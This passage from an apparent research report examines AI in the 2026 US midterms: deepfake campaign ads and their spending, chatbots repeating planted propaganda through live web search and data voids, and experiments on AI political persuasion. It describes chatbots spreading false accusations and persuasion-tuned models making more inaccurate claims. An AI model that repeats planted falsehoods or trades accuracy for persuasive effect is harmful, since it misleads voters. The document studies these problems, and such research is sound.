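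Meduza reports that the intelligence agencies had found no proven attempt by Russia to hack election systems or campaign networks. Himes told reporters that nothing suggested either the capability or the intent to interfere with voting itself, but he described a "pretty robust influence environment".

The report isn't public, so these statements are second-hand. Both men belong to the party whose candidates most of the known videos attacked, which gives them a reason to stress the Russian threat. Their reassurance about hacking is more believable because it doesn't serve that interest. It also matches the findings of outside researchers, who saw plenty of propaganda but no tampering with votes. But the assessment dates from two weeks before election day, so it can't cover anything that happened after it was written, and a lack of proven attempts doesn't mean that nobody tried.

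### AI in the parties' own advertising

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's Senate campaign organisation, released an 85-second online ad in which an AI-generated version of Texas Senate candidate James Talarico speaks to the camera. Most of what the fake Talarico reads comes from the real Talarico's old social media posts. Between posts, he makes admiring remarks such as "oh, I love this one too". According to Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, there is no evidence that the real Talarico ever made these remarks.

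The committee said that Democrats were panicking at Talarico's own words. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that it had only "visualized" those words, but had no comment on the remarks the committee had added. A narrator calls the ad a "dramatic reading". The words "AI GENERATED" stay on the screen for almost the whole ad, but they are small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner. Farid, who examines fakes for a living, didn't notice the label when he first watched the ad.

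In June another ad, from Citizens for Sanity, a group aligned with President Trump, showed Talarico in a dress singing a parody of a show tune, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Tuquero (2026) reported that people had viewed the ad millions of times. An ad from Paxton's campaign showed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

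Republicans used the same methods on each other in the Texas Senate primary. Ken Paxton's campaign used AI to show his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Small print at the end called some of the footage satire. Cornyn's campaign replied with an AI-generated video of Paxton driving two women labelled as mistresses. Cornyn's campaign also mocked another rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" in a video that carried no disclosure (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Georgia, Republican Mike Collins's campaign used AI to make Democratic Senator Jon Ossoff appear to say that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram.

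The best-known Democratic user of AI was Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who wasn't running in the midterms. One of his videos showed Trump and senior officials crying in handcuffs. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported in March that the Democratic Party's national committees had not tried to match the NRSC's use of AI. Ossoff's campaign promised not to use deepfakes that showed opponents saying things they had never said.

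Some campaigns used AI to generate ordinary background footage, such as a handshake, rather than deepfakes. Others used it to show an opponent beside an unpopular figure. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans had made opponents appear alongside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, has kept the most careful running count of political ads that used AI. Its researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and checked suspicious images themselves. They had identified 33 ads by May, with $19.7 million spent on them. The count rose to 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September, then to 220 ads and more than $137 million by 11 October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg,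 2026) compares that last sum with less than $50,000 in 2024.

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total, citing the journalism institute Poynter. That total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. In Wesleyan's October count, Republicans accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending. Democrats accounted for 11 percent of the ads and 14 percent of the spending as of September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The rest came mostly from issue groups and independent candidates.

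The $187 million is the cost of running the ads, not what campaigns paid for AI. An ad with one AI-generated handshake counts in full, as does one built around a deepfake, so the total overstates spending on ads that show faked candidates. It also undercounts AI use, because nobody can spot every AI-generated image.

AI ads were a modest part of the campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) reports that ads benefiting the two parties' Senate candidates cost $463 million in just the two weeks to 11 October. The AI ads the researchers had found in all kinds of races over the whole election cycle cost less than a third of that.

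Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, thinks Republicans used AI more because their voters were more comfortable with it and their leaders had praised it. The White House also set an example with its own AI-generated posts. Republicans themselves said the ads were cheaper and easier to make, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Part of the gap could come from how researchers find the ads, since a deepfake of an opponent is more likely to make news than a synthetic crowd scene, but that is unlikely to explain a several-fold difference.

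More than 70 percent of the 220 videos in the October count carried no notice that they contained AI. The true share is probably higher, because disclaimers help researchers find AI ads, and convincing fakes without them are the most likely to be missed. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the missing labels. The 70 percent figure doesn't separate generic footage, such as a handshake, from a candidate's invented speech, where a missing label matters much more.

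### How 2026 compares with 2024

In the 2024 presidential campaign, political deepfakes were mostly still images that circulated on social media. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 deepfakes from May to December 2024, using an academic database, fact-checkers' reports and news alerts. The collection included 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. Donald Trump was in 48 percent and Kamala Harris in 34 percent.

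Nearly two-thirds of the collection appeared on six days in mid-August, around the time of the Democratic convention, with 50 deepfakes on 18 August. The researchers found that such spikes tended to come shortly before major campaign events, but they stress that they studied correlation, not cause. All the statistically significant spikes fall in that one week, so the pattern is weak evidence about the rest of the campaign.

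The 231 deepfakes from 2024 and the 220 videos from 2026 were counted differently, so the similar totals do not mean that nothing changed. Postiglione and colleagues collected deepfakes from social media, regardless of who made them, and left out any that had since disappeared. Wesleyan's researchers counted paid ads, including some with no deepfake in them. Only the spending figures are directly comparable, and they rose from almost nothing to more than $137 million.

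The biggest changes were in who made the fakes and how good they were. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed fake pictures of Trump into a set of real ones without saying so. In 2024 a consultant to a Democratic candidate caused a scandal by arranging a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice. By 2026 a national party committee was putting its logo on a lifelike fake that talked for more than a minute, and defending it to reporters. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving from covert use of AI to open, labelled use.

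Russian tactics changed less. Storm-1516 told much the same lie about Talarico as it had about Walz two years earlier, and again relied on influencers to spread it. Better AI may have made the fake witness cheaper to produce or more convincing.

### Whether any of it changed a result

Published evidence neither shows nor rules out that AI changed the result of a race in 2026. The $187 million total reported after the vote measures spending, not how many people an ad persuaded or whether an ordinary attack ad would have worked as well.

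The election result doesn't show whether a false video changed votes either. A candidate targeted by one might win by less than they would have otherwise, or lose a race they would have lost anyway. By the time the video appeared in the Texas Senate race, some people had already voted, and the campaigns and their allies had spent about $96 million on advertising for the race in the previous two weeks.

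Political strategists told Reuters that AI-generated videos can be persuasive, but many of them make such ads or advise people who do. Linvill is more doubtful. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, though he thinks propaganda can strengthen what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, Alethea's founder, believes that operators in the last weeks of a campaign try to affect turnout by stirring up anger or fear. If she is right, a study that only measured whether voters switched candidates would not detect the effect.

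Ridout worries about damage that wouldn't show up in any single election result. Candidates may spend their time denying things they never said, and voters may decide they can't believe anything. This fear is reasonable, but it isn't yet based on measurements. To measure the Talarico video's effect, researchers would need to know which Texans saw it before they voted and compare them with similar Texans who didn't.

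## Can AI chatbots spread propaganda themselves?

Chatbots can repeat propaganda to people who have never visited a propaganda site. In October 2026, for example, some chatbots repeated the false accusation against James Talarico. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether propagandists cause it deliberately.

### How a planted page reaches an answer

The quickest way for a false claim to get into a chatbot's answer is through live web search. Before answering a question, many chatbots send a query to a search engine, copy text from some of the pages it finds, and give that text to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer largely from that text, so a propagandist only needs to get a page into the search results.

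Propagandists could also try to influence a chatbot through its training data, but this is slower. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. A propagandist's pages would have to enter the collection, get past the developer's filters and be numerous enough to affect what the model learns. The propagandist would then have to wait for the developer to release the new model, which usually takes months.

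Live search is also better documented, because chatbots often list the pages they used, while developers rarely publish their training data. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an alleged fraud that relied on AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. According to the FBI, an Oregon man manipulated these summaries to convince women that he was a professional American football player. He and an accomplice allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims.

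The evidence on training data is less direct. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The same pattern held for other countries with little media freedom. This suggests that a state can influence models by controlling much of what people write in a language, but it doesn't show that a few hundred planted websites could do the same.

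### The morning after the Talarico video

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites, asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Google's AI Overview did too, citing pages that didn't mention the accusation. The claim almost certainly came from live web search, since no developer could have trained and released a new model overnight.

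Answering only "yes" would have been literally true, because the man in the video had accused Talarico, but a good answer also had to explain that the accusation was unverified or fake. The chatbots may have had little information to draw on, since Lead Stories dated its fact-check 21 October, the same day as NewsGuard's test. The council reports that only some models repeated the claim, but three named failures are too few to calculate a failure rate. Neither Google nor Microsoft answered NewsGuard's requests for comment.

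The lack of a rebuttal is an example of a data void, a subject with so little reliable information that false material fills the search results. Researchers first used the term for search engines, but it applies equally to chatbots that rely on them. A void around breaking news may close within a day or two, once reporters have checked the story, but one around an obscure claim can last for years because journalists have little reason to debunk something hardly anyone has heard.

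### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

Some researchers think Russia is deliberately planting material for chatbots to find, a tactic they call large language model (LLM) grooming. Their main example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and publish no original reporting. The Daily Declaration (2025) reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, linked the network to TigerWeb, a company based in Crimea. It also cites the American Sunlight Project's estimate that the network publishes over 3.6 million articles a year.

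Few people read the sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than people. Riddle adds that the sites' operators design them to rank highly in searches, and that Viginum found systematic attempts to link to them from Wikipedia articles. Such links could make the sites look more trustworthy to search engines and to the software that collects training data.

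This is decent evidence that the operators wanted machines to find their pages, but operators optimised websites for search engines long before chatbots existed. They may also publish in bulk to impress whoever pays them.

In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. That figure became the best-known evidence for LLM grooming.

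In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for grading answers. They also said the prompts were obscure and that NewsGuard had mixed up answers that repeated a falsehood with those that flagged it as disinformation.

For their own test on 22 April 2025, the researchers used 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard, and three covered well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five matched very specific Pravda stories, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave them 416 answers.

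Only 21 answers (5 percent) supported the false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8 percent), none of them in response to questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited Pravda when they could find little else, and that a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject to see such an answer.

The breakdown by chatbot also counts against the idea that Pravda was behind most of the errors. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers but never linked to a Pravda site. Copilot provided most of the Pravda links, usually while treating the claim with some caution. Only four answers in the study used Pravda links to support a falsehood. But an answer without a link could still reflect what the model learned in training, which this study couldn't detect.

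Its effective sample was also smaller than 416, because the researchers repeated the same 13 questions in English on a single day. By then NewsGuard had published its report, which may have given the chatbots rebuttals they lacked when NewsGuard tested them. The same problem affects an informal retest that the University of Technology Sydney published that November (UTS, 2025), in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

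The two explanations are compatible, because data voids explain why a chatbot finds a bad page, while grooming concerns why someone put it there. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Pravda were trying to exploit voids, it would concentrate on niche subjects instead of copying everything. That is a fair point about intent, but a network that publishes millions of articles could fill many voids without targeting any. The evidence supports data voids as the main reason chatbots cite Pravda, but it doesn't settle whether Pravda's operators intended this.

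### Why the failure rates differ so much

Part of the disagreement comes from how testers count a chatbot's refusals to answer. In 2024, NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on stories linked to Storm-1516, the operation behind the Talarico video. According to Lawfare, some of these stories came from fake local newspapers such as the "Boston Times". In June 2025, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on a broader range of false news stories (NewsGuard, 2025).

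| Result | 2024 test (570 answers) | June 2025 test (330 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 32% | 28% |
| Gave no answer | 25% | 12% |
| Corrected the claim | 43% | 60% |

NewsGuard treated refusals as harmless in 2024, but counted them towards a 40 percent "fail rate" in 2025. Under the 2025 rule, the 2024 fail rate would have been 57 percent. NewsGuard tested different stories each year, so the table can't prove that chatbots improved, but it shows how much the fail rate depends on the grading.

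The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites NewsGuard figures that show the share of false answers rising from 18 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28 percent in January 2026. That test used only ten false claims, so including one or two unusually difficult ones can change the result considerably. NewsGuard also has some commercial interest in the subject because its business is rating news sources, though its later work with NPR produced a fairly reassuring result.

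For that July 2026 test, NewsGuard and NPR chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and compared the answers with ordinary search results.

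The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine was counted as leaving the story unchallenged when every relevant link on the first page repeated it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines. Google's summaries usually corrected the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

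NPR's result is consistent with what happened with Talarico, because a chatbot can be good at rejecting familiar propaganda and still be unreliable on a story that has just appeared. The false stories NPR used dated from December 2025 to July 2026, so fact-checkers had often had weeks or months to respond, while the Talarico accusation was less than a day old.

NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports the data-void explanation, as do some chatbots' responses to a false claim that over a third of Taiwan's population had signed a petition to impeach its president. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik in support of the claim. Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of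 a group of fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. In NPR's test, however, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

How a chatbot uses a source therefore matters more than whether it cites one. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of answers about global conflicts. That is much higher than Alyukov's 8 percent, but it covers far more outlets than Pravda, and an answer may cite state media only to report what a government claims.

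### What voters ask, and what the companies promised

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a June 2026 Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). Around four in ten use them to search for information. The share who ask about elections must be smaller, but the survey figures don't show how much smaller, or how many people asked about Talarico while the chatbots were getting the answer wrong.

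Many of the wrong answers chatbots give voters probably have nothing to do with propaganda. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers four chatbots gave about elections contained a factual error. In Brazil, the campaign group Ekō found chatbots giving false election information and recommending candidates, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026).

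Chatbots' accuracy can also depend on the language used. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on American elections. All six rejected false claims at high rates in English, but their accuracy on general questions fell by 16 percent in Spanish. Spanish answers often had the main fact right but left out an exception or detail the voter needed. NPR and Alyukov tested only in English, so their results may be too optimistic for voters who use other languages.

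In September 2026, Google and Microsoft announced safeguards for the midterms. Microsoft acknowledged that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". The Talarico accusation was this kind of information, and both companies' products repeated it weeks later. One case can't show how many other errors the safeguards prevented, but it does show that they didn't reliably cover breaking news.

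### Warning users or declining to answer

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines put a warning on queries that fall into a data void, and pass the warning on to any chatbot that uses the results. Google already shows such warnings in ordinary search, though inconsistently. The warning also has to come early in an answer, because many readers won't reach the later paragraphs. When NPR asked Meta AI about a fabricated story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the chatbot attributed the story to a real French magazine and didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

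Companies can also stop their AI from answering certain questions. After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This works for questions someone has already reported, but it doesn't help people who asked before then. Google told NPR that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still included useful context and links.

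Whether it helps for an AI tool to decline to answer depends on where the user goes next. In NPR's test, ordinary search results did better than AI summaries but worse than chatbots. Removing a doubtful summary and leaving the links should therefore help on average, while sending chatbot users to a search engine might not. Broad refusals can also support censorship. Lin and Blachez found in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (2026) that Chinese chatbots failed to correct pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for Western ones, mainly because they often declined to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

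A narrower rule would suit a case like Talarico's better. If a serious accusation against a candidate is only hours old and no reliable outlet has confirmed it, the chatbot could say so in its first sentence and leave out the details. Reliable reporting could then supply the missing facts. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may also greatly improve a model's answers once the model is trained on them, so a rebuttal published too late for one election could still help in the next.

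## Can AI change political opinions and votes?

Conversations with AI can change political opinions. In experiments with tens of thousands of people, a chat of about ten minutes shifted participants' opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and part of the change remained a month later. But none of these experiments measured votes, and the researchers paid people to have political conversations that few voters would start themselves.

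### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured its effect as the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

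Some participants instead read a 200-word argument written by AI. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinions 2.94 points (41 percent) more than its written messages did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 shifted them 3.60 points (52 percent) more. The messages therefore shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A conversation contains more argument than a 200-word message, so the back-and-forth may not explain the whole difference.

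*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because a gap of about three points is hard to detect without a very large sample.

When the British researchers contacted participants again a month after their chat with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained. That is a substantial share for one short chat, and it makes it less likely that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

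### What makes a model persuasive

In these experiments, giving the model personal information to tailor its arguments, a tactic many people fear AI will use on voters, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. None of the several methods tested, including training on participants' age, gender and party, added more than one point.

Size mattered more. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained the later one differently after initial training.

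The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. The small model can run on a laptop, so a political operator could use a persuasive chatbot without relying on a leading AI company's product or getting past its safeguards.

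The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values worked less well. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but the pattern held across different models, instructions and training methods.

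### The cost in accuracy

An AI model with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. The researchers compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70 to 56 percent.

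False claims don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When told to make things up, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the link between persuasiveness and inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. A campaign could therefore spread falsehoods unintentionally by choosing the most persuasive chatbot.

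Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the best model, training, instructions and personal information would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate.

### Voters in three countries

People's opinions about famous candidates are usually firmer than their opinions about a particular policy. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on whether AI can change opinions about candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate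 by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than expected from campaign ads. The AI had more success with people who opposed its candidate than with those who already supported the candidate. It also did better when it talked about policies rather than personality.

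The team ran similar experiments with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland around those countries' 2025 elections. Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports that the effect in Canada was nearly three times as strong as in the United States. It fell by more than half when the researchers restricted what the AI could use to make its case. The largest shifts, more than 10 points, were among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Voters probably had weaker opinions about that subject than about Trump.

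The chatbots had instructions to stay factual, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones.

A 3-point shift on this scale measures a change in how strongly people support a candidate, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. Someone whose support for Harris rises from 5 to 8 out of 100 will still vote for Trump, but a move from 49 to 52 could change someone's vote. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the results don't show how people would react to an AI posing as an ordinary voter.

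### AI against campaign ads and trained persuaders

Lin's team compared its results with those of ads in other experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a more direct comparison as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. It measured the share of participants who took the side the AI or ad argued for.

Chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points and a video's was 5.9. That comparison is weaker because a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used an adjusted figure from an earlier study. The videos lasted no more than a minute, whereas the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words, so part of the chatbots'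 advantage may come from people spending more time with them.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error overlap, and the study covered only two issues. But a Claude model also shifted opinion the most on both issues in the earlier experiment, which makes Claude's lead more believable.

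The results also complicate the finding about facts, because the instruction to use evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Without that instruction, GPT-5 often suggested actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative, and conversations with such suggestions tended to produce larger shifts. The researchers didn't assign this tactic at random, so it may not have caused the larger shifts.

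In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

| Persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
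| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

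The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The AI therefore seems to have won by supplying more information rather than through better rhetoric. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

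These results apply to typed conversations between strangers. They don't show that AI would beat a canvasser on the doorstep, or a friend.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team contacted participants again. Among the 2,782 who gave new ratings, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The one-month results therefore overstate how long persuasion lasts, at least after a single conversation.

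### From opinions to actions

Campaigns need people to act as well as agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

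Conversations lasting about seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Because participants gave real personal details, this is stronger evidence of influence than a rating on a scale, but signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a mixture of all the strategies. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a modest relationship between the two effects. But their results don't support using changes in opinion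 to measure changes in behaviour.

Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. In an election, a chatbot that encouraged supporters to vote might therefore matter more than one that argued with opponents.

AI also did better than people at raising money. Canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years fundraising for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

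### Deepfakes and ready-made propaganda

A chatbot persuades by answering a person's objections with more arguments, whereas a deepfake supplies false evidence that something happened. The experiments on conversation therefore provide little evidence about how well deepfakes work.

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren on 5,750 Americans. Nearly half of those who saw the scandal in a deepfake video believed it, but a written headline or an audio recording was about as convincing. The researchers used 2020 technology, so today's fakes may deceive more people. Even so, the result suggests that much of a deepfake's power comes from the story, which a propagandist could also spread without AI.

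In the same study, participants tried to tell real political videos from fake ones. Supporters of different parties were about equally good at spotting the fakes, but they differed greatly in whether they accepted the real videos as real. People can use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine footage that embarrasses their own side.

Vaccari and Chadwick, in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not fool more people than a version that revealed the trick, but they left more people unsure whether the video was real. Those who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media, so a fake can do some damage even if hardly anyone believes it.

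Politicians may benefit from this doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician dismiss the story as false. The denials won back some support after text reports but mostly failed against video, and they didn't reduce people's general trust in the media. These findings are fairly reassuring, but they depend on people believing video, and that belief may weaken as convincing fakes become common.

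Written propaganda is closer to a chatbot's arguments, but it can't respond to the reader. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues tested articles from real covert campaigns and versions written by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of Americans who read no article agreed with the propaganda's main claims. Agreement rose to 47 percent among those who read an original article and 44 percent among those who read a GPT-3 version.

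*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* compared 24 models and found that the largest were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones. AI may therefore help propagandists mainly by making articles cheaper to produce rather than more convincing. They still have to find readers, which most of the covert campaigns exposed in 2026 failed to do.

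### Why the effect shrinks outside the laboratory

The people in the experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. A real campaign has to find voters willing to discuss politics with an AI, and those voters are likely to be unusual. They may be more interested in politics and harder to persuade, or more open to argument than most people.

People also give political messages less attention outside a survey. In the contest with human persuaders, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, but a voter scrolling on a phone may give a political message only a few seconds. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but is rarely that much more persuasive. A mediocre video can therefore have more influence than an excellent chatbot if it reaches far more people.

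Most of the experiments had one AI argue for one position and usually measured its effect immediately afterward. In an election, voters also hear from the other side. If two rival campaigns used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, their effects could largely cancel out.

Traditional campaigning has had little effect on votes when tested in real elections. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined the results of 40 field experiments and ran nine more. Their best estimate of the average effect of ads and personal contact on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Campaigns sometimes changed minds when they contacted voters months in advance, but the effect faded before election day. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point.

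AI might do better than this, since it beat ads under the same laboratory conditions, but its advantage would have to persist despite the same obstacles. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. It still concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat, because campaigns would struggle to get enough people to use them. The later models that Chen's team tested may be more persuasive, but campaigns would still face that difficulty.

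Campaigns that use AI openly may also annoy voters. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. They varied whether a person or a chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

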